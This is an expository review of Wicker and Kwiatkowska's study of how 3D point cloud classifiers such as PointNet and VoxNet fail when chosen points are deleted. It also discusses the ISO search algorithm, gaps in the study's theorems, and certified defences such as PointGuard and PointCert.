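# Wicker and Kwiatkowska's study of how 3D point cloud classifiers fail when points are removed

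## How the networks read a point cloud, and why they looked robust

In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (2019), Matthew Wicker and Marta Kwiatkowska of the University of Oxford studied neural networks that recognise objects from sets of points in three-dimensional space. They found that these networks keep most of their accuracy when many points are removed at random, but often give a wrong label when someone deletes a few well-chosen points. In one example, deleting 32 of 2,048 points led a network to label a man in a winter coat as a plant.

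Kwiatkowska's group had already spent some years on methods for testing and verifying image classifiers. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defined a network's decision as safe if no permitted change within a small region around the image alters the label. Its method divides the region into a finite number of steps and searches it exhaustively, layer by layer through the network, so that it finds a misclassification if the region contains one. This requires full access to the network. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced a method that does not need this access. It frames the search as a game in which one player picks a visual feature of the image and the other picks pixels inside it to change. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with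 Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) extended the game to compute upper and lower bounds on the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified one. The guarantees cover distances that measure how far the input values move, but not a count of how many values change, which is the natural measure when points are deleted.

### Point clouds, test data and adversarial examples

A point cloud is a set of 3D points (x, y, z) that usually lie on the surfaces of objects. Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran (2026) explain in *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* that the points come in no particular order. The data also doesn't show which points belong to the same surface. An image is easier to handle in this respect because every pixel has a fixed place in a grid and known neighbours.

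Outdoor point clouds mostly come from LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from their reflections. The cloud gets sparser with distance, rain and dust degrade it, and the sensor records only the sides of an object that face it. Missing points are therefore normal, and a network that could not cope with them would be of little use on a vehicle.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska used three datasets. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed models of 40 kinds of object, such as chairs, lamps and airplanes, and ModelNet10 is a subset with ten kinds. Researchers turn a model into a point cloud by sampling points from its surface, which yields a complete shape with no noise or hidden sides. KITTI contains about six hours of real traffic recorded from a car with stereo cameras and a LiDAR, and its point clouds, unlike ModelNet's, have gaps. ModelNet40 is still a common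 benchmark. The best overall accuracy on it in the survey by Kamal and colleagues is above 96%, though they warn that a few large classes dominate the figure and that accuracy on rare classes is often below 50%.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network misclassify it. In the definition that Wicker and colleagues used for images, the network classifies the original correctly but gives a different label to an altered version within a set distance of it. Many attacks on image classifiers change almost every pixel by a tiny amount. Wicker and Kwiatkowska thought this unsuitable for point clouds, which people already find hard to recognise, because moving every point slightly may destroy the shape. They deleted points instead, and called any such deletion "occlusion", whether or not a real obstacle could cause it. An attacker with white-box access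 knows the network's weights and architecture, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

### PointNet

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first deep network that takes a point cloud without first converting it to a grid or images. The network had to handle unordered input, since a computer can list a cloud of n points in n! orders and the label should be the same for all of them.

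PointNet solves this in three steps. First, a small network, written h, turns the three coordinates of a single point into 1,024 numbers, called features. The same h, with the same learned weights, processes every point, and in the basic version of PointNet the result for one point does not depend on any other point. The next step is max pooling: for each of the 1,024 features, the network keeps only the largest value that any point produces. A cloud of any size thus shrinks to one list of 1,024 numbers, and the order of the points no longer matters, because a maximum is the same in whatever order one goes through the candidates. Finally a second network, written γ, turns the pooled list into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. For a cloud S the whole computation is

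f(S) = γ( max h(x) ), with the maximum taken feature by feature over all points x in S.

Qi and colleagues plotted individual features and found that each took high values in its own region of space. A feature's pooled value therefore indicates, roughly, whether the object has a point in that region. Other ways of handling point order were less accurate on ModelNet40. A network that received the points as a sorted list reached 45.0% accuracy and one that averaged the features reached 83.8%, compared with 87.1% for max pooling.

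The full PointNet also has two small alignment networks, or T-Nets. The first computes a 3×3 matrix that transforms the coordinates of all the points, so that objects in different poses are positioned more uniformly. The second computes a 64×64 matrix that does the same for features at an intermediate stage. Together they raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%. Each T-Net is a miniature PointNet with its own max pooling over the whole cloud, so its matrix depends on which points are present and affects the features of every point.

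### The critical point set

Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points and discards the rest. Suppose point A has feature values (0.9, 0.1), B has (0.3, 0.7) and C has (0.5, 0.6). The pooled list is (0.9, 0.7). C supplies neither maximum, so deleting it doesn't change the list. Deleting B lowers the second pooled value from 0.7 to 0.6, which is C's value. A and B are therefore critical in the full set, and C becomes critical once B is removed.

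Qi and colleagues stated the general fact as their Theorem 2. For every cloud S there is a critical point set C_S and a larger "upper-bound shape" N_S such that

f(T) = f(S) whenever C_S ⊆ T ⊆ N_S, and C_S has at most K points,

where K is the number of pooled features. The output stays exactly the same, in other words, as long as every critical point is still there and no new point falls outside the upper-bound shape.

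The proof builds C_S by taking, for each feature, one point that attains the maximum. There are K features, so C_S has at most K points. N_S contains every position in space whose features are all at or below the pooled values. Any cloud that contains C_S and stays inside N_S has the same maxima as S, so γ computes the same output. Wicker and Kwiatkowska define the critical set slightly differently, as the points whose individual removal changes the pooled features. The two definitions agree unless several points tie for a maximum, in which case removing any one of them leaves that maximum unchanged.

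The protection this gives depends on the size of the critical set. The theorem's bound is weak, since with K = 1,024, every point in a cloud of 1,024 could be critical. In practice the set is much smaller, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska counted about 450 to 500 critical points in typical ModelNet clouds of 2,048. In Qi and colleagues' published pictures, the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton.

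The theorem treats h as a fixed function of one point, which is true only of the basic network, without T-Nets. In the full network, a point that supplies no maximum in the main pooling step may still supply one inside a T-Net, and removing it then changes the features of all the other points. One has to keep the critical points of all three pooling steps to guarantee an unchanged output.

### The evidence from random deletion

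Qi and colleagues backed the theorem with experiments on ModelNet40, using the basic network, without T-Nets, and clouds of 1,024 points. With half the points missing, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points if they had sampled the original cloud at random, and by 2.4 if they had used farthest-point sampling, which spreads the points evenly over the surface. Added points also did little harm. A network trained with stray points kept more than 80% accuracy when they made up a fifth of the cloud. The team also tested how well a network labelled the parts of an object, using simulated Kinect depth camera scans from six random viewpoints, which left whole sides of the object missing. The overlap between predicted and true parts, averaged over the shapes, fell by 5.3 percentage points, although here the training data included partial scans.

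The theorem alone cannot explain the deletion figures. Its condition, that every critical point survives, almost never holds when half the points are removed at random. Even for an object with only 20 critical points, the chance would be less than one in a million, and real critical sets are far larger. The networks in this test must have lost about half of their critical points and still got most labels right. The better explanation, which Qi and colleagues also mention, is that h is continuous, so points close to each other have similar features. When a critical point is removed, a neighbour on the same surface can usually supply almost the same maximum, and random deletion thins out the cloud without emptying any one area.

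Tolerance of missing points should break down once the cloud is so thin that neighbouring points are far apart, and later measurements support this. In *Low-Density 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2026), networks trained on 1,024 points lost accuracy sharply when the test clouds had fewer than about 160. PointNet++, a successor that applies small PointNets to local groups of points, classified only 34.45% of clouds correctly at 64 points. Tolerance of missing points also does not carry over to every kind of damage. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) tested networks trained on ten classes against 15 types of corruption, including rotation, distortion and simulated LiDAR scanning. In one set of runs, PointNet's accuracy fell from 89.9% on clean shapes to 66.3% on corrupted ones, and PointNet++'s fell from 89.0% to 75.6%.

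At the time, though, the natural comparison was with networks that work on grids, and PointNet performed very well against them. The standard example was VoxNet, which Maturana and Scherer had presented in 2015 as a fast recogniser for robots. VoxNet divides the space around an object into 32×32×32 cells, or voxels, and estimates how likely each one is to be occupied. It then applies convolutions, in which small filters slide through the grid and compute a weighted sum of the cells they cover at each position. This lets the filters respond to local patterns such as edges and corners. The first layer has 32 filters of 5×5×5 cells and the second has 32 filters of 3×3×3. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each 2×2×2 block, and two fully connected layers produce the label. Because a rotated object fills different cells, VoxNet classifies several rotated copies and combines the results.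 Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 83% on ModelNet40 and 92% on ModelNet10.

Qi and colleagues trained VoxNet and PointNet on the same ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points and then removed points at random. With half the points gone, VoxNet's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0%, even though it used 12 views of each object. PointNet's accuracy, with one view, fell by 3.7 percentage points.

Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to PointNet's use of critical points, and VoxNet's design is consistent with that explanation. A cloud of 1,024 points fills at most about 3% of the 32,768 cells in VoxNet's grid, so the object is already a thin shell, and random deletion leaves holes all over it. Each hole changes the weighted sum at every filter position that covers it. VoxNet max-pools only over small blocks, so a strong value in one part of the grid cannot make up for a loss in another.

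By 2017, PointNet had a theorem and experiments that seemed to show robustness to missing data, but neither covered deliberate deletion. The theorem guarantees that the output stays the same if only non-critical points are removed. It puts no limit on how much the pooled features or the label can change once even one critical point is gone. The experiments did remove critical points, but at random, so they measured the average effect of deletions scattered over the whole object. Someone who chooses which points to delete can remove a critical point together with the neighbours that would have replaced it.

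Wicker and Kwiatkowska argued that the small critical set that made these networks look robust also makes them easier to attack. The chance that a randomly chosen point is critical equals the share of critical points in the cloud, so random loss is less likely to do damage when the critical set is small. But a small set also leaves an attacker with only a few points to target. *Beyond Defenses* (2026) likewise traces part of the weakness of such networks to max pooling, which makes the output depend heavily on a few critical points.

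## The search for a damaging deletion, and what it can guarantee

To find out whether a small critical set really helps an attacker, Wicker and Kwiatkowska needed a way to find the most damaging deletions. They posed the search as an optimisation problem. Let x be a point cloud, |x| the number of its points and N(x) the label that the network gives it. The task is to

minimise |x| − |x′| over all x′ ⊆ x with N(x′) ≠ N(x),

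or, in words, to change the label by deleting as few points as possible. The smaller this number, the more fragile the network is on that cloud. Trying every deletion is out of the question. A cloud of n points allows 2^n − 1 of them, which for 2,048 points is a number with 617 digits.

### Why they counted points

Most attacks on image classifiers measure an alteration by the largest change to any input value, or by the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs. Under either measure, changing every value slightly counts as a small alteration. Such a change could distort the shape of a point cloud, and it makes little physical sense for voxel grids, where it would put a faint trace of an object in all the empty space. An attack that minimises the number of changes leaves most of the cloud as it was.

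Deletion also poses a technical problem for these distances, which compare two clouds point by point and so require both to have the same number of points, as Naderi and Bajić explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023). Other measures can compare clouds of different sizes. The Chamfer distance, for example, adds up the distances from each point in one cloud to its nearest neighbour in the other. But it is always zero when measured from the reduced cloud to the original, because every remaining point is still in its old place. For this reason, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019), which introduced another deletion attack at about the same time, simply counts the removed points.

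### The critical set in PointNet and VoxNet

Wicker and Kwiatkowska narrowed the search with the critical set. They split each network into two parts, N(x) = M(L(x)), where L turns the cloud into pooled features and M is the final network that turns those features into a label (Qi and colleagues' γ). The critical set is then

C = { x_i ∈ x : L(x without x_i) ≠ L(x) }.

In the basic PointNet, deleting non-critical points does not change the classification as long as the critical points remain, so an attacker can start by deleting the critical ones.

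The definition is much less useful for VoxNet. Wicker and Kwiatkowska first give a rule modelled on PointNet, under which an occupied cell is critical if its value after convolution is the largest in its pooling block. But several input cells contribute to each value, and a cell's influence, which they call its salience, varies continuously. They say this puts every input point in the critical set, so they ranked the points by salience and called the top 25% critical, to match the share they had measured in PointNet.

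For VoxNet, then, the size of the critical set is a setting of the search, so we can't learn anything about the network from it. The points outside VoxNet's top quarter still affect the features, though less than those inside it, whereas PointNet's non-critical points have no effect on them.

### Iterative Salience Occlusion

The search algorithm, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), takes as inputs the network, the cloud x, the correct label y and a stopping condition g. It works on a copy of the cloud, x′, in four steps.

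1. Compute the critical set of x′ and rank its points by salience. Wicker and Kwiatkowska leave the ranking method open, but it must not repeat an order until it has used all the others.
2. Go through the points in that order and delete each one, unless this would raise the network's confidence in y. Stop as soon as the label is no longer y.
3. Go through the deleted points and put back every one whose return leaves the label wrong.
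4. If the label is wrong but the stopping condition does not yet hold, restore the whole cloud and try a new order. If the label is still right, return to step 1 with the thinned cloud, in which other points have now become critical.

The user chooses the stopping condition, which can be any wrong label, one particular wrong label, a certain drop in confidence or a time limit. The text calls this condition g, but the printed pseudocode loops "while g" when it should loop "while not g". If g means "the label has changed", the printed loop would end before deleting anything, because the label of an untouched cloud has not changed.

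For example, suppose a cloud has five points with two features each: a = (5, 1), b = (4, 0), c = (1, 6), d = (0, 3) and e = (2, 2). The label is right as long as the two pooled values add up to more than 8, and confidence rises with the sum. The pooled values are 5, from a, and 6, from c, so the sum is 11. Deleting b, d and e, three-fifths of the cloud, leaves both values unchanged.

ISO considers only a and c. Suppose it deletes a first. Then b supplies the first maximum, the pooled values are (4, 6), and the label holds with a sum of 10. Deleting c as well leaves (4, 3), and the sum of 7 changes the label. ISO then tries to restore each point. Restoring a gives (5, 3), which sum to exactly 8, so the label is still wrong and a stays in. Restoring c as well would correct the label, so c stays out. ISO therefore deletes only c, and no smaller deletion is possible.

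### Finding critical points without seeing inside the network

Computing the critical set from the pooled features requires white-box access. Wicker and Kwiatkowska claim in Theorem 1 that black-box access is enough for PointNet if all the weights in the final network M are non-zero. The attacker deletes one point at a time and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the point is critical.

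The argument holds in one direction for the basic PointNet, since deleting a non-critical point cannot change the output. (With T-Nets it can, so the test may pick up extra points.) But deleting a critical point does not always change the output, even if every weight is non-zero, because a change in the pooled features may not reach it. PointNet's final network contains rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose M had a single such unit, which adds the two pooled values from the example above and subtracts 20. The sum is 11 − 20 = −9 with the full cloud and 10 − 20 = −10 without a, so the unit outputs zero both times. The test therefore misses a, although a is critical and both weights are 1. Changes can also cancel out when some weights are positive and others negative. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* relies on the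 same assumption, that the output changes if and only if the deleted point is critical.

This probably matters little in practice. A real final network has hundreds of units, and a change in the pooled features is unlikely to vanish in all of them. On objects from KITTI, Wicker and Kwiatkowska found that black-box ISO reduced PointNet's accuracy by exactly as much as the white-box version at every level of deletion they reported. It was slower, averaging 24.28 seconds per object against 5.06, as expected when every point needs its own query. The attacker still needs to see the network's scores, because deleting a single point will rarely change the label.

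### Does an exhaustive search find the smallest deletion?

In Theorem 2, the stronger claim, Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue that if ISO tries every order of the critical points, it will find the smallest deletion that changes the label, whenever one exists. They reason that trying every order covers all possibilities, and that step 3 puts back any point ISO deleted unnecessarily.

The algorithm as printed falls short of this, as an example with three points shows. Let u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (0, 0), and let the network's confidence in the correct label depend on the pooled values as follows.

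| Points left | Pooled values | Confidence in the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| u, v, w | (1, 1) | 0.8 |
| v, w | (0, 1) | 0.9 |
| u, w | (1, 0) | 0.9 |
| w | (0, 0) | 0.1 |

Deleting u and v together changes the label, and no smaller deletion does. Both points are critical. But deleting either one first raises the confidence from 0.8 to 0.9, which step 2 forbids, so ISO rejects both, in either order. Every later pass starts again with the full cloud, so ISO never finds the deletion. The theorem's conditions allow such a network, since one hidden layer is enough to produce any four confidence values.

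A second gap arises when two points tie for the largest value of a feature. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's definition of critical points excludes them unless they are critical for another feature, but deleting both might change the label.

The theorem can fail even without ties and without the confidence rule, because each pass works through the critical set that ISO computed at the start. Suppose the label holds only while one feature stays high and at least one of three others does too. Point a supplies the first feature, with a′ a close runner-up, and c1, c2 and c3 each supply one of the other three. Deleting a and a′ changes the label. But a′ is not critical while a is present, so ISO deletes points only from a, c1, c2 and c3, and the label changes once all three c points are gone. ISO then restores a if it had deleted it, and reports a deletion of three points when two would do. The printed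 version also discards its earlier results whenever it restores the full cloud, although Wicker and Kwiatkowska mention that a slight change would make it return the best one found.

One can repair all of this for the basic PointNet, but the algorithm would have to drop the confidence rule, count tied points as critical, recompute the critical set after every deletion and store its best result. Until it has removed every point in a smallest damaging deletion, at least one of the remaining points in that deletion must supply a maximum, so some order of deletions will remove them all.

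The repaired theorem would still be of no practical use. A typical critical set has around 450 points, which can be ordered in about 10^1000 ways. The entire cloud has only about 10^617 possible deletions, so trying every order would take longer than the brute-force search that the critical set was supposed to replace.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska's runs lasted a few seconds per object. They reserve "verification" for algorithms that guarantee a minimal adversarial example or prove that none exists, and call everything else heuristic search. By that standard, ISO with a time limit is a heuristic search, even though their conclusion calls it a verification approach. If it finds a deletion that changes the label, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on the reduced cloud, and the smallest damaging deletion removes no more points than this one. A damaging deletion may still exist if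 ISO finds none.

### Guarantees against deleted points

A proof of safety needs a lower bound on the size of a damaging deletion, meaning a number of points that can be deleted without changing the label, whichever points are chosen. Later researchers obtained such bounds by wrapping the network in a new classifier that splits up the cloud and takes a vote on the label.

Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, take many random samples of k points from the cloud, let an ordinary network such as PointNet label each sample, and choose the most frequent label. By default they used k = 16 and 10,000 samples, and trained the network on similarly small samples. If an attacker deletes only a few points, most samples would not have contained any of them. For a cloud of n points of which the attacker deletes r, the share of possible samples that avoid all the deleted points is

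q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. At worst, all the samples that drop out had voted for the winner, and all the votes for the runner-up survive. The winner's share of the original vote, p_y, then falls by 1 − q, while the runner-up's share, p_e, stays the same. The label is therefore safe if

p_y − p_e > 1 − q.

With 2,048 points, samples of 16 points and 100 deletions, the probability q that a sample contains none of the deleted points is about 0.45, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 55 percentage points.

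There are too many possible samples to count every vote, so Liu and colleagues estimate the two shares from their 10,000 samples with 99.99% confidence, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. They report certified accuracy, the share of test clouds that the method labels correctly with a guarantee covering a given number of changes. Certified accuracy was 64.3% for 100 deleted points on ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points. Smaller samples are less likely to contain a deleted point, but they make the classifier less accurate when there is no attack.

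Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, removed the element of chance. They divide the cloud into 400 non-overlapping groups using a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a point's coordinates into a seemingly random group number. The network labels each group, and each label counts as one vote. Since a point belongs to only one group, deleting it can change only one vote. Suppose "chair" beats "stool" by 300 votes to 60. Each deletion can at worst move one vote from chair to stool, which shortens the lead by two. After 119 deletions, chair would still win by at least 181 to 179. A 120th could produce a tie, which a fixed rule then settles. In general, the result is guaranteed not to change for a number of deletions up to half the lead, rounded down. If the rule for ties favours the runner-up, one vote is subtracted from the lead before halving.

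PointCert's certified accuracy on ModelNet40 was 79% against 50 arbitrary changes in clouds of 10,000 points. Moving a point can affect two groups, the one it leaves and the one it joins, but deleting a point affects only one, so the same 79% holds for 100 deletions. One hundred points are 1% of these clouds but were about 5% of the smaller clouds in Liu and colleagues' test, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

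Both guarantees apply to the vote, not to a PointNet that classifies the whole cloud at once, which is what ISO attacked. Both teams also proved that no larger guarantee is possible without assumptions about the underlying network. A method that relied on the network's max pooling, for instance, might guarantee more. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes a related limit, that such certificates never evaluate the underlying classifier on the full range of inputs.

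Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also used ISO to attack ordinary classifiers, and both concluded that existing deletion attacks are too weak, but their evidence is at most suggestive. Liu and colleagues observed that an undefended network's accuracy under ISO was sometimes higher than PointGuard's certified accuracy. But that compares two different classifiers, and certified accuracy is a worst-case figure. Zhang and colleagues observed that deletion did less damage than adding or moving the same number of points. This could also be because deletion is a more limited kind of attack, since adding a point can raise a feature above its current maximum, while deleting one can only lower it to the next-highest value in the cloud. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) found that Wicker and Kwiatkowska's method of choosing points succeeded less often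 than its own and needed more points, but that test used the chosen points as starting places for moving or adding points, not for deletion. None of these comparisons measures how close ISO comes to the smallest damaging deletion.

Among newer work on certificates, *MMCert* (2024) extends random sampling to models that combine several types of input. Its guarantee covers an attacker who changes, adds or deletes a limited number of elements in each type. Other methods cover moved points instead of deleted ones. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) splits a cloud into frequency bands, classifies each separately and bounds the total distance an attacker can move the points. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) analyses a PointNet directly, without a vote, by bounding its max-pooling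 step with linear functions. Its tests allowed each coordinate to shift by up to 0.005, and one of the networks it checked took only 16 points as input.

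## What the experiments measured

Wicker and Kwiatkowska retrained PointNet and VoxNet on ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and objects from KITTI's LiDAR recordings, which gave them six models to attack. On the ModelNet test sets, the retrained networks came within 4% of the accuracy their inventors had reported. For each model, Wicker and Kwiatkowska then picked 200 test objects and ran ISO on each, with a limit of 2 seconds per object on ModelNet10 and 5 seconds on ModelNet40. As a baseline, they deleted each object's points in one random order until the label changed, and counted the deleted points.

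The KITTI task was much easier than understanding a street scene. KITTI comes with boxes that people drew around the objects in each recording. Wicker and Kwiatkowska took the points inside the boxes and kept only the clouds dense enough to recognise easily. The networks had to label each of the resulting 5,000 clouds as a car, a truck or something else.

### Accuracy under random and chosen deletion

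| Network and dataset | Deletion | None | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet10 | random | 86.1% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| PointNet, ModelNet10 | ISO | 86.1% | 27% | 5% | 0% |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | random | 82.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.3% |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | ISO | 82.5% | 17.9% | 4.1% | 0% |
| PointNet, KITTI | random | 73.0% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| PointNet, KITTI | ISO | 73.0% | 49.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
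| VoxNet, ModelNet10 | random | 79.8% | 72.1% | 66.9% | 51.9% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet10 | ISO | 79.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | random | 76.1% | 60.9% | 39.1% | 12.3% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | ISO | 76.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | random | 71.5% | 55.5% | 30.0% | 13.5% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | ISO | 71.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the ISO rows at 25%, an object counts as correct if the network labelled it correctly at the start and ISO found no damaging deletion of up to a quarter of its points in the time allowed. A longer or better search could only lower these figures, so they are upper limits on worst-case accuracy. A figure of zero means that ISO found a damaging deletion for every object tested.

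Only about a quarter of the points in a typical ModelNet cloud are critical for PointNet, but deleting a quarter of the points did not reduce its accuracy to zero. Wicker and Kwiatkowska attribute this to other points becoming critical as the first ones are removed. On ModelNet40, deleting the first quarter of the points cut accuracy to a little over a fifth of its original value, and deleting the second quarter cut it to a little over a fifth of what remained.

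PointNet was far more robust to point removal on KITTI. About half of the objects it had labelled correctly were still labelled correctly after every deletion of up to half their points that ISO tried. This may be because each object in this task has only two possible wrong labels, compared with 39 on ModelNet40. As with PointNet, black-box access did not change ISO's results for VoxNet on KITTI, and it raised the average search time only from 1.16 to 1.44 seconds.

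With 200 objects, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about plus or minus 7 points. A measured 0% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 1.5%. These margins are much smaller than the gaps between random deletion and ISO. Even the smallest gap at 25% deletion, 23 points for PointNet on KITTI, has a margin of only about 9 points if the two figures are treated as independent. Some ModelNet figures, such as 17.9%, are not multiples of half a percentage point, as shares of 200 objects would be, so Wicker and Kwiatkowska must have used a different number of objects there or averaged the results in some other way.

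### Single cases and summary claims

In one of the most striking results, PointNet labelled a man in a winter coat as a plant after only 1.6% of his points were removed. In another, PointNet recognised a car with 94% confidence, but ISO changed the label to "sofa" by deleting 26 points. Random deletion had to remove 1,905 points before the network called the car a sink. With VoxNet and the same car, ISO had to delete 56 points and random deletion 1,385.

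Such small deletions were not enough for every object. PointNet still labelled more than a sixth of the ModelNet40 objects correctly when ISO could delete up to 512 points. The network's confidence in its wrong label, "sofa", was also only 32.3%, as expected from a search that stops as soon as the label changes. A user who rejected low-confidence labels would have caught this error, but an attacker could set ISO to stop only when the network gives a wrong label with high confidence.

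Some of Wicker and Kwiatkowska's summary claims are broader than their results:

- Their abstract says that deleting at most 6.5% of the input can reduce "these networks" to 0% accuracy in the worst case. The figure comes from VoxNet on ModelNet40. PointNet kept 17.9% on the same dataset after a deletion almost four times as large.
- They write that every model fell below 10% accuracy once ISO could delete half the points. Five of the six did, but PointNet on KITTI kept 37.5%.
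- They put the amount by which random deletion overestimates robustness at around 60%. At 25% deletion, the gap ranges from 23 to 71 percentage points and averages 55.

The KITTI exception matters most because it is the only test of PointNet on data from a real sensor. Even there, random deletion understated how vulnerable PointNet is to missing points. With half the points removed, random deletion lowered its accuracy by one percentage point, while ISO lowered it by more than 35.

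### An earlier attack by deletion

Two other teams had already posted deliberate attacks on 3D networks when Wicker and Kwiatkowska wrote that, to their knowledge, work on the robustness of these networks had "focused entirely on randomized occlusion". Xiang and colleagues (2019) moved and added points in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, first posted in September 2018. Their attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, even when they chose the wrong label in advance. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) deleted chosen points in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, a preprint four months older than Wicker and Kwiatkowska's.

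Zheng and colleagues wanted to score each point by how much its deletion would raise the network's loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. Deletion is all or nothing, so one can't take its gradient. They therefore approximated it by sliding a point towards the centre of the cloud, where it carries little information about the shape. A single backward pass through the network then gives scores for all the points at once:

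s_i = −r_i² · ∂L/∂r_i,

where L is the loss and r_i is the distance of point i from the centre. A high score means that moving the point inwards would raise the loss. To check the approximation, they compared thousands of clouds from which they had deleted 100 points with clouds in which they had moved the same points to the centre. PointNet gave both versions the same label more than 95% of the time. For the attack itself, they deleted the five highest-scoring points, recalculated the scores for the rest, and repeated this until they had deleted 200.

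In earlier work, deleting chosen points from ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points reduced PointNet's accuracy to 44.3%, whereas deleting 200 random points left it at 87.7%. Accuracy fell to 58.5% for PointNet++ and to 64.2% for DGCNN, a network that computes features from the relations between neighbouring points. The study's central finding, that chosen deletions do far more harm than random ones, was therefore already public. Wicker and Kwiatkowska added a search for the smallest damaging deletion, an attack on a voxel network and a test on LiDAR data.

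Zheng and colleagues also deleted the points that supplied the most pooled features. This critical-set rule left PointNet's accuracy at 58.1%, clearly higher than when they chose points by saliency score. The difference was larger on 3D versions of handwritten digits, where accuracy was 80.0% with the critical-set rule and 49.2% with saliency scores. Evidently, a point can supply many features without mattering much to the label.

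Zheng and colleagues' rule differs from ISO in that it does not use the label, whereas ISO checks how each deletion affects the network's confidence. ISO's figure of 17.9% after deleting a quarter of the points is not directly comparable with their 44.3% after deleting a fifth, although it looks stronger. The clouds and trained networks differed, and ISO searched for the smallest deletion for each object, while Zheng and colleagues always deleted 200 points.

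The saliency attack also raises doubt about whether some of the changed labels are errors. The deleted points tended to cluster in meaningful parts, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues observed that people would also take several of the remaining shapes for other objects. If a lamp without its base no longer looks like a lamp, it is reasonable for a network to give it another label. This is unlikely to explain the misclassification of a car that has lost 26 points, but it could account for some of ISO's successes at 50% or 75% deletion, where nobody tested whether people could still recognise what was left.

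### Is max pooling the cause?

Wicker and Kwiatkowska attributed the classifiers' failures to the critical set, but their experiments do not isolate its effect. Unlike the random baseline, ISO targeted critical points and could test many deletions on each object, keeping the ones that worked. Comparing ISO with a search that picked candidates at random under the same time limit would have shown how much the critical set contributed.

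The VoxNet results also show that a network can be fragile even if it does not max-pool over the whole cloud. VoxNet pools only within small blocks of its grid, yet ISO did more damage to it than to PointNet on all three datasets.

Tan and Kotthaus (2023) ran a more direct test in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*. They replaced PointNet's max pooling with three alternatives and attacked each version by moving a single point. They chose the point using Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output, and then shifted that point step by step to lower the score of the predicted class. They also measured how unevenly the contributions were spread, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all points contribute equally and close to 1 if a few dominate.

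| Pooling | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | Points supporting the label, of 1,024 | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% | 397 | 0.91 |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% | 719 | 0.53 |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% | 868 | 0.49 |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% | 548 | 0.57 |

The type of pooling affects how well the network resists this attack. Tan and Kotthaus suggest that a network is safer when it relies on more points, which fits the first three rows. Median pooling does not fit, because it relied on fewer points than average pooling and still resisted almost every attack. Their explanation is that one extreme value barely affects a median. All three alternatives made the network less accurate on unaltered objects.

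These results don't transfer directly to deletion. The attack on PointNet moved its point by about half a unit along each axis, in a space two units wide, and a moved point can push a maximum up as well as down. For average pooling, simple arithmetic gives some idea of what deletion could do. If an attacker deletes r of n points, a feature's average changes by

r / (n − r) × (average over all points − average over the deleted points).

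The factor r / (n − r) is 1.3% when 26 of 2,048 points are removed and one third when a quarter of the points are removed. Average pooling should therefore limit the effect of very small deletions, unless the layers after it are unusually sensitive, but it protects much less against large ones.

PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN all rely heavily on max pooling, so pooling does not explain the differences between them. Zheng and colleagues suspect that DGCNN holds up best because it captures more local and global structure, which compensates for missing points. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* also found DGCNN harder to fool than PointNet. Its attack succeeded on 89% of ModelNet40 objects with PointNet, moving 36 points on average, and on 62% with DGCNN, moving 107. About half of the points selected in PointNet were critical, and about 80% were critical or among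 the five nearest neighbours of a critical point, even though the search started from a random selection. This supports a link with the critical set, but a critical set spread along the whole object will have many neighbours anyway.

The ranking of the networks depends partly on the attack. Tan and Kotthaus's attack, which moves a single point, fooled PointNet++ 99.1% of the time, slightly more often than PointNet. It fooled DGCNN 90.9% of the time and PointMLP, a newer network, 52.9% of the time. But to fool PointNet++, it had to move the point about 16 units on average, far outside the object, where a simple filter for stray points would probably remove it.

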